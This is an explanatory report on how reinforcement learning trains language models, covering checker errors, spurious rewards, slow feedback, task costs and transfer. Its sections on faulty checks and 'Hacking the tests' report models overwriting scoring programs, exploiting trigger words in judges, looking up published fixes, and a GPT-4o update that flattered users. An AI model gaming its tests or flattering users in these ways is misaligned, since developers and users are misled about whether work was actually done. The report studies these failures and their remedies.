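A checker can help at two different times. In training, it decides which attempts should change the network, so the benefit carries over to other problems. After training, it can pick out a correct solution from a large number of attempts at one problem. AlphaProof's results show both effects:

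| Method | Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network with a short search | 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Same network with a longer search | 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training on variants of the problem | 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| The same, for longer | 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates. The first row mostly reflects the original training, and the second shows what 360 times as much search adds. More search could not have replaced the training, because the finished network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more steps. In the last two rows, the system generates hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem and trains on them, so training and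 search are hard to separate.

By late 2026, AI systems have moved well beyond competition problems and solved open research problems in mathematics, some of them famous. Proof checkers have confirmed several of the proofs. Coding models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is usually impossible to tell how much of a particular result came from training, because many of the mathematical results also relied on a great deal of computation while the system worked on the problem.

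Searching over thousands of attempts requires an extremely reliable checker. Suppose a model finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts. With a perfect checker, 10,000 attempts give it a 63% chance of success. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong solutions, it will let through about 100 wrong ones for each correct one, and the user won't know which to trust. Heavy search should therefore work better with Lean than with ordinary software tests.

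### A checker that makes random mistakes

Training can tolerate much more error, provided that the errors are random. Let t be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the policy is right with probability p, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,t + (1-p)\,f = f + p\,(t - f)$$

Suppose a checker accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, and gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts. Let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, raising p by 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.07. The checker's errors weaken the signal, but while t and f stay fixed, the policy can still increase its expected reward only by being right more often. If t equals f, the expected reward doesn't depend on correctness, and if t is below f, training favours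 wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. The average gap between the training weights of correct and wrong answers is

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{q\,(1-q)}}, \qquad q = f + p\,(t-f)$$

Here q is the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table compares the checker in the example with a perfect one, for large groups:

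| Chance that the policy is right | Accepted answers that are correct | Gap, compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 50% | 82% | 70% |
| 90% | 98% | 56% |

The same checker therefore does far more harm on hard problems. When the policy is right only once in 100 attempts, about 22 of every 23 accepted answers are wrong.

In the simplified model that Rad and colleagues analyse, accuracy eventually approaches 100% whenever t exceeds f, however small the difference. They tested this threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when t was greater than f and fell when it was smaller, but the runs with corrupted rewards did not catch up with the run with correct rewards in the time available. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final score was 20.8 with correct rewards. With t − f at 0.3, it was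 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

Other experiments found that some models can learn from very noisy rewards. One team reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that t was 0.6 and f was 0.4. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the team reversed only 30% of the rewards, a collapse the formula does not predict.

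### Errors that a policy can seek out

The calculation treats t and f as fixed. In practice, a checker's mistakes usually depend on what the answer looks like, and the policy can change that. Suppose the checker always accepts answers that contain a certain word and makes no other errors. If a share s of the answers contain the word, and the rest are right with probability p, the expected reward is

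$$\mathbb{E}[r] = s + (1-s)\,p$$

At the start, the share s of answers containing the word might be 1%, so an audit would find hardly any errors. But every answer with the word gets a reward of 1, while the others get only p on average, so training makes the word more common. Once 99% of answers contain it, improving p from 20% to 90% raises the average reward by less than 0.01, so further training does very little to teach the policy the task.

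Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the true answer. With a correct checker, their models improved from about 20% to about 90%. They then added one fault at a time:

- A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format.
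- A checker that rejected every answer in English delayed it for longer. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector.
- A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" stopped progress early, at 64% accuracy. The model began its answers with the word and mostly continued to reason correctly.
- A checker that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

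The two words led to different results because they came with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues took the model's answers from before training and compared the true scores of those containing a trigger with the average. Common triggers that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, while those that appeared in better answers tended to stop progress early.

A checker's error rate before training can be misleading. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one, progress stopped early. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because it had learned to aim too high or too low.

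Using a correct checker every tenth step restored most of the progress where learning had stopped early. Preventing the collapse required one every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These faults were artificial, but similar things happen with real checkers that are language models. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

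### Improvement from random rewards

If coin tosses decide the rewards, t equals f and the formula predicts no learning. Yet when Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the more recent AIME 2025.

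One explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete the text of 55% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) linked the gains from spurious rewards to particular layers that retrieve memorised answers.

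Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, based on the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. The limit is proportional to a token's current probability, so it leaves more room for tokens that are already likely. Random rewards can then strengthen the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's was to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies this limit, but concludes that under random rewards the limit mainly concentrates the model's choices. It argues that contamination does not explain its own results, because its training data did not appear among Qwen's listed sources.

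There is strong evidence that Qwen memorised problems from MATH-500, but memorisation can't explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. The effect of training depended sharply on whether the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random rewards seem able to bring out a skill or memory the model already has, but there is no good evidence that they teach new mathematics. To show that a particular check taught a model something, a developer should compare it with random rewards, preferably on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

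### Hacking the tests

A model that writes software often works on the same computer as the tests that check its work, so it may be able to change them. This is a much more direct way to earn reward than finding an input the tests missed. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that scored it. By the end of training, it was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In experiments of this kind, the model's first attempts to cheat often failed, and it stopped trying for a while, then tried again later and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned any reward.

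Models do not always learn to cheat when they can. In another experiment, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Two of six did so after imitating another model's solutions, although only 1.2% of those solutions contained cheating. Weak tests can also be harmless if the model finds no general way to exploit them. When researchers trained a model on the incomplete tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, its training score was about 8 points too high, but its accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The number of incorrect solutions that passed the tests did not grow over 800 steps.

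Among 13 leading models working with software tools, the share of attempts that exploited the scoring program ranged from none to 22%. Several remedies have worked at least once:

- Better protection of the scoring programs reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing honest success.
- An automated repair process fixed 9 of 11 programming tasks that were open to cheating, at a total cost of $3.60.
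- Researchers identified a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that went with cheating, and gave less training weight to attempts that showed it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose to 12%.
- Removing the cheating examples before a model imitates another's solutions kept it from inheriting the habit.

In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) try to prevent faulty checks by reversing the usual order of construction. Their system first specifies a solution and how to check it, then builds the environment and computes the correct answer from it.

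Most of these results come from small experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none measured how faulty checks affect training on long tasks with software tools. The best evidence on current commercial practice comes from interviews. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. The quality interviewees mentioned most consistently was resistance to reward hacking, and one said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

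The interviewees described models that searched for a published solution or looked through a project's later versions, where a programmer had already fixed the bug. They said making a check reliable takes many rounds of testing and repair. They also avoided tasks that no model ever passed, partly because such a task might be impossible. Models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but it remained a top concern.

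### Glitches in games

Computer games have faulty checks too. A bug in Montezuma's Revenge let a program collect points forever, which did nothing to get it through the temple. Go is much safer because its rules are short and the winner depends only on the final board, but a program could still exploit a bug in the software that counts the score.

Lean also needs protection, because it lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step and finish the proof later. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that leaves a "sorry" behind, and a separate final check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

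A game is easier to protect than a programming task, partly because the player has little access to it. A program playing an Atari game can only move the joystick and press the button, whereas a coding model may be able to edit files, install software and search the web. All episodes of a game also share the same rules, so fixing a bug once fixes it for every future episode. Every programming task needs its own tests, so a developer who adds 10,000 tasks has to get 10,000 sets of tests right.

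## What happens when feedback is slow, costly or late?

A test suite can check a program in seconds, but a language model may take hours to write it. Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, so even a perfect check is of limited use if each attempt takes half a day.

"Slow feedback" can mean that an episode takes a long time, costs a lot of money, or has many actions between a decision and its reward. These problems don't always occur together. A car crash test is over in a second but destroys a car. It costs almost nothing to ask a tenant whether a letter got the landlord to repair the boiler, but the answer may take weeks. A program that controls a building's heating can run all winter and still receive a score every minute.

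### A Go game, a mathematics answer and a software task

AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a game of 150 moves took about a minute. To play 4.9 million games in three days, it had to play more than 1,000 at once. Each game took a lot of computation because the program ran 1,600 simulations before every move, but it needed no people or outside software.

Tokens are a convenient measure of episode length for language models. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 originally used about 12,000 tokens on a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. At 100 tokens a second, 12,000 tokens take two minutes. The cost is also small. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Even if generating them had taken all 147,000 GPU hours of R1's reinforcement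 learning, each answer would have cost about 6 cents at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

Software tasks are much longer. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). OpenAI's model o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. METR let it use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and Ord guesses that it wrote about 1 million. Writing 1 million tokens at 100 a second takes almost three hours.

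Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made about 26 attempts at each question, which cost roughly $1.40 per question by the calculation above.

| | Self-play game of Go | Mathematics answer | Long software task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per episode | About 1 minute | About 2 minutes | Almost 3 hours |
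| Computing | About 240,000 search simulations per game | At most 6 cents per answer, or $1.40 per question | About $2,400 per task over all attempts, for tasks in general |
| Longest delay before the reward | About 150 moves | About 12,000 tokens | About 1 million tokens |

Running episodes in parallel produces more of them in the same time, but it doesn't reduce what they cost. It also can't remove the wait between updates, because a policy-gradient method needs new attempts from the latest policy. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 updates, which would take two weeks if each had to wait only for a two-minute answer, and more than three years if each had to wait for a software task of almost three hours.

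Developers can avoid some of this waiting by training on attempts from a slightly older policy. But Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, notes that a language model's training may become unstable or stop improving even when its attempts are only moderately out of date. Programs that learned Atari games, by contrast, could reuse old episodes freely.

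### At most one bit

A long delay also means that a lot of work produces very little information. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a policy succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when p is one half and falls towards zero as success becomes either certain or impossible. The tokens in the attempt don't add to it, because the model wrote them itself and the result is the only part of the reward that comes from outside.

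| Chance of success | Bits per episode | Tokens per bit, 12,000-token answer | Tokens per bit, 1-million-token task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 12,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 26,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 149,000 | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1 million | 88 million |

Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A million tokens of text therefore provide about 3 million bits, while a million-token software task with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning has reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

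These are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that a model may learn much less. Information also varies in value. A model gains little from learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord looks for the inefficiency in benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He finds that developers typically needed 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this finding rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly anyway.

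### Bits about the right thing

A small amount of information can improve a model substantially. In training, R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers, each marked right or wrong. Those marks carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, which is usually less than a phone photo. The training made R1-Zero about five times as likely to solve an AIME problem.

Millidge, who once agreed with Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on this question, now explains such results by how relevant the bits are to the task. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, including the many that have little to do with whether a task succeeds, whereas every bit in reinforcement learning concerns success. Millidge reports that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be practically impossible in pretraining.

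He also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives it a target at every token. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model already assigns high probability to most of its own tokens, so those targets contain little new information. Imitating only the successes also discards what the model could learn from its failures.

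Ord and Millidge disagree less than the title of Ord's essay suggests. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning supplies few bits of information and works only when the model is already close to what it needs to become. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", in which the model imitates examples of the kind of work it will later practise, so that some of its first attempts succeed.

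### 12,800 trained networks

A graded score can make even very slow episodes worthwhile. In neural architecture search, one network proposes a design for another. The system trains the second network and uses its accuracy on examples held back from training as the reward. Each episode therefore includes the full training of a network, but Irpan reports that the method produced designs matching the state of the art after 12,800 episodes; AlphaGo Zero played almost 400 times as many games.

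Irpan credits the reward, which lets the learner detect even a design change that raises accuracy from 70% to 71%. If the only reward were a pass for beating the best existing design, and one proposal in 100 passed, each proposal would provide 0.08 bits, and 12,800 proposals would provide about 1,000. If the reward instead placed accuracy in one of 16 equally likely bands, each proposal would provide 4 bits, for a total of about 51,000. Almost every design also earns some reward, so the learner can compare designs from the start.

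Another advantage of architecture search, according to Irpan, is that design choices tend to affect accuracy fairly independently, so the learner can judge one without getting all the others right. In software, however, one wrong line can make every test fail, so a graded reward would probably help less than the success of architecture search suggests.

### Rewards and critics along the way

Developers can give a coding model partial credit for each test its program passes, or for finding the faulty file before it repairs anything. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, even one with many possible values. A few bits would still be several times what a pass-or-fail result provides.

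A learned critic, or value function, can give feedback during an episode without a new reward. Suppose it estimates the chance of success at 30% when the model starts, 60% after the model finds the bug, and 20% after the model deletes a file it needed. Finding the bug gets a credit of +0.3, and deleting the file gets −0.4. GRPO would give both actions the same credit.

All of this depends on the critic being right, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one for text. Millidge reports that in language models, methods that use a critic have generally done worse than simpler GRPO-style methods. He speculates that this may be partly because a language model is already so finely tuned that a critic's systematic errors do more harm than the noise it removes would.

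### Training over several turns

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, compared training with and without a critic on tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. They used four environments:

- Bandit, a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs.
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which a wrong push can be impossible to undo.
- Frozen Lake, a grid where the player sometimes slips in an unintended direction.
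- WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three environments and 3 billion for WebShop. Episodes had at most five turns. On Bandit and Sokoban, training with PPO, which uses a critic, lasted longer before collapsing. GRPO, which has no critic, was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because the random slips make the value of a position hard to estimate. Both methods worked in WebShop, where the model did well from the start.

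On the simpler tasks, performance often rose and then collapsed. The model began repeating a few phrases that had earned reward, whatever the situation, a failure that Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". Its attempts became so alike that their rewards hardly differed, which left it little to learn from. The shrinking differences in reward gave some warning of the collapse. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90.

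The team's remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting situations where the model's results vary most. On Frozen Lake with a critic, dropping the least varied quarter of the attempts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping half prevented it. StarPO-S also removes the penalty for drifting from the starting policy and lets the probability of good actions rise further in each update. Overall, StarPO-S delayed or prevented collapse and had higher success rates than the original method.

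The number of actions a model takes before it gets feedback also affects how well it does. The model solved 12% of Sokoban puzzles with one action per turn, 34% with up to six, and only 22% with up to seven. Reusing each batch of attempts for five or ten updates slowed learning, which fits Millidge's point about outdated attempts.

Late rewards may also teach a model to stop reasoning. During training on Sokoban, the model's written reasoning fell from an average of 307 tokens to 90. Models trained without reasoning did about as well on most versions of the puzzle and better on one. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward at the end reinforces lucky trial and error as well as sound reasoning, and they found incoherent reasoning in attempts that earned high rewards. But reasoning also shrank in Bandit, from 66 tokens to 18, even though the reward there follows a single choice, so delay can't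 be the whole explanation. These small models may have learned that the tasks needed little reasoning.

### Simulated tools and world models

If the real environment is slow or expensive, a model can practise in an imitation of it. Programmers can write the imitation by hand, as with copies of shopping sites and office software. A neural network can also learn to predict what the environment will do next, and researchers call such a network a world model. Many copies of either kind can run at once and return to a saved situation, without sending real emails or buying real goods.

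ZeroSearch, a 2025 project, used a language model in place of a search engine. This simulator wrote documents in response to queries from the model being trained, and the developers made these documents gradually less helpful during training. About 64,000 queries to Google through a paid service would have cost $587, compared with $71 for running a simulator with 14 billion parameters. A model trained with that simulator did slightly better than one trained on real searches.

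World models also use information that reinforcement learning usually leaves out of its updates. A program's error message may contain hundreds of bits, but a standard policy-gradient method doesn't train the model to predict it. A world model learns from every response from the environment, much as a language model learns from every token in pretraining.

Errors add up in a long simulation. If a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, about 37% of its 100-step episodes will be free of mistakes. A policy can also learn to exploit these mistakes, just as it can exploit those of a reward model. AlphaZero could search through simulated games safely because it had the exact rules.

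### Learning from live users

A popular product produces real feedback without a simulator. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use data from its users to build training tasks. Cursor has also trained directly on users' reactions. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit while someone is writing code, and the person accepts or ignores the suggestion within seconds. In 2025, Cursor described how it rewards the model for accepted suggestions and penalises it for rejected ones. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and staying silent 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

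$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took one and a half to two hours, but with more than 400 million requests a day, each round could still include a great many reactions.

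This works well for short suggestions with an immediate response. It would be much harder with the letter to the landlord, because few users would return weeks later to report what happened. A developer also can't try sixteen different letters on the same landlord and compare the results. Quick reactions are easier to collect, but training on them may reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards for a GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew because the model flattered users.

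### The price of a task

Most training environments for language models are still built to order, and Barber and Denain asked people in the industry what they cost:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

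Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The cost of copying a spreadsheet program can be spread over hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

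Mechanize estimates that training uses $2,400 of computing per task, so a developer who buys a $200 task to save money may waste twelve times its price training on it. Buyers therefore consider how difficult a task is. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A result still carries 0.88 bits at a 70% success rate, compared with 0.14 at 2%, but the model has much more left to learn from the task it nearly always fails, so the number of bits is an incomplete guide to a task's value.

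### Longer tasks at OpenAI

AI agents now complete many tasks that take people hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often they succeed without human help on work that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
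|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Late rewards could cause this by making long tasks harder to learn, but success would also fall if the agents had learned every step equally well, because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour, and the longer tasks took twice as long, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure is 35%, a smaller drop than this simple model predicts, perhaps because researchers hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it.

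OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may also explain part of the improvement since March. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks judged successful.

Success rates differed more between kinds of work than between the two lengths. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users. A computer can test such code for speed and correct output, so an automatic check evidently doesn't guarantee a high success rate. But the two jobs also differ in difficulty, and we can't tell from the agents' success at work which rewards they received in training. Researchers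 also complained about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Poor research judgement might result from feedback coming too late or from a lack of good examples to imitate.

Agents do much better on benchmarks than in daily work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long in estimates based on METR's tests as in OpenAI's own data. Benchmark tasks are tidier than daily work and may resemble the tasks agents train on. The two sources also measure task length differently, since METR timed people who knew the field but were new to the particular task. To find out how much the timing of rewards matters, a developer would need to train copies of one model on the same long tasks, rewarding some copies along the way and others only for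 the final result, and then compare them on new tasks of different lengths.

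## Does skill learned in training environments carry over to other tasks?

A Go program trains on the same game it will later play. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, and nobody expected the chess network to play the other two games. This match between training and use is easy to overlook because a board game provides it automatically.

Language models are rarely trained on the exact tasks they will be used for. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 26,000 mathematics questions, among other tasks, but the answers to those questions were already known. Such training is worthwhile only if the model also gets better at questions it hasn't seen, and preferably at other kinds of work. Researchers call this "transfer".

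### Memorised levels

The easiest kind of transfer is from some levels of a video game to others. Atari games show the player nearly the same situations every time, so a high score could come from a general skill or from a memorised route. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, to distinguish the two. A program generates each level at random, so the layout and enemy positions change while the rules stay the same.

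"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" (2020) tested networks trained from scratch with PPO on sets of between 100 and 100,000 game levels. In almost every game, networks trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels. In some games it took 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

Training always lasted 200 million steps. With 100 levels, that is 2 million steps per level, enough to learn a separate solution to each. With 100,000 levels, it is only 2,000 steps per level, so a general rule, such as jumping over gaps, is more useful than remembering where each gap is. A network earns the same reward whether it wins by memory or by skill, so the reward alone does not favour the general rule.

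In many games, training on more levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this happens because a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, where learning easy levels helps the network with harder ones.

In a second experiment, the levels always came in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. The networks became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

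Self-play usually gives a board-game program enough variety, though KnightCap's games against itself were too similar.

### More puzzles or more kinds of puzzle

For a language model, variety can mean more problems of one kind or more kinds of problem. He and colleagues compared the two using their automatically written puzzles. They kept the total at about 16,000 problems and changed the number of puzzle types:

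| Puzzle types | Problems of each type | Score on Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 65.9 |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

The largest number of puzzle types gave the best result, but 25 types did slightly better than 100. The researchers drew the types at random, so the particular types in each sample may also have affected the results.

Big-Bench Hard is not a completely independent test either, because the researchers got ideas for puzzles by showing a language model one problem from each of the benchmark's task types and asking it for related keywords. Better evidence of transfer comes from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, where the score rose from 82.3 to 91.4. On a harder version of Big-Bench Hard, the trained model scored 14.3, up from 11.2, but always giving the most common answer for each type of task would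 have scored 13.1.

### From poker to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to tasks that differed more from the training environment. They trained language models to play three two-player games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The reward depended only on who won. They then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

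| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Training the smallest model by having it play only poker raised its average score to 43.4, compared with 39.7 when it was trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

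The choice of opponent mattered too. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but progress levelled off as the learner found ways to exploit that opponent.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach reasoning habits that also help in mathematics. A poker player with the lowest card might work out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, much as a mathematician splits a proof into cases. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the explanation, but a language model labelled the games and solutions, and a habit can appear in both without having transferred from one to the other.

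Only base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, made large gains. The two models that had already received more training gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points. Similarly, the smallest base model at first won 18.7% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged across six games. After training on three of those games, it won 59.5% across all six. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training.

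Much of what the models learned from the games may therefore be skills that ordinary training also teaches, such as reasoning at length before answering. Qwen models are also known to improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Octothinker, which is based on Llama, gained 8 points.

### Games, mathematics and code compared

Training with automatic checks usually uses mathematics and code. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared how well skill learned from these subjects and from games carries over to other tasks. Three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text symbols, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three then answered 3,100 new problems from Reasoning Gym,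 a collection of 31 types of reasoning problem.

| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

All three kinds of training helped with problems the models had not practised. Training on games beat training on mathematics by a small margin, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. It did better on algebra and graphs but worse on geometry.

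The comparison may favour games because each game task can produce a new starting situation every time, while a mathematics problem stays the same. With 32 groups of attempts in each of 100 updates, every mathematics problem would have come up about 32 times. The Procgen results suggest that this repetition encourages memorising, so a larger set of mathematics problems might have closed the gap.

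Reasoning Gym is also fairly close to the training tasks, since games are one of its categories. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on more distant tests, which covered competition mathematics and real software repairs. Transfer was also limited for R1-Zero, which excelled at competition mathematics but not at following instructions.

### Office work

*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer between tasks that resemble paid work. The researchers built 5,465 simulated office tasks using copies of 223 business applications. In one, an agent has to pay a company's invoices. Those over 10,000 need approval first, a rule the agent has to find in the company's records. A program then checks that the agent made the right changes and no others.

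They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 1,516 of these tasks using reinforcement learning. They measured transfer on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks that use none of the applications in the training set. The model passed 37.6% of them before training. Within 40 updates, its pass rate rose to between 38.3% and 41.3%, and it stayed in that range while the reward on the training tasks kept rising.

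Even the early gain is uncertain. Every version tested during training scored above the original, but only one of 18 comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. At a pass rate near 40%, a single run through 600 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model soon learned whatever would transfer, then kept fitting the training tasks. Something similar happened with small sets of levels in Procgen. The model could still have improved on the test, since another model scored higher, at 51.2%.

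Faulty checks could also be part of the explanation. A weaker model, which passed only 32.3% of AutomationBench, wrote them. When Jiang and colleagues examined 1,324 tasks that went unsolved in eight attempts, 52% had a check that required something the instructions never mentioned. They repaired those checks before training, but others may have had smaller faults. A model that learned to satisfy faulty checks would earn more reward without getting better at office work.

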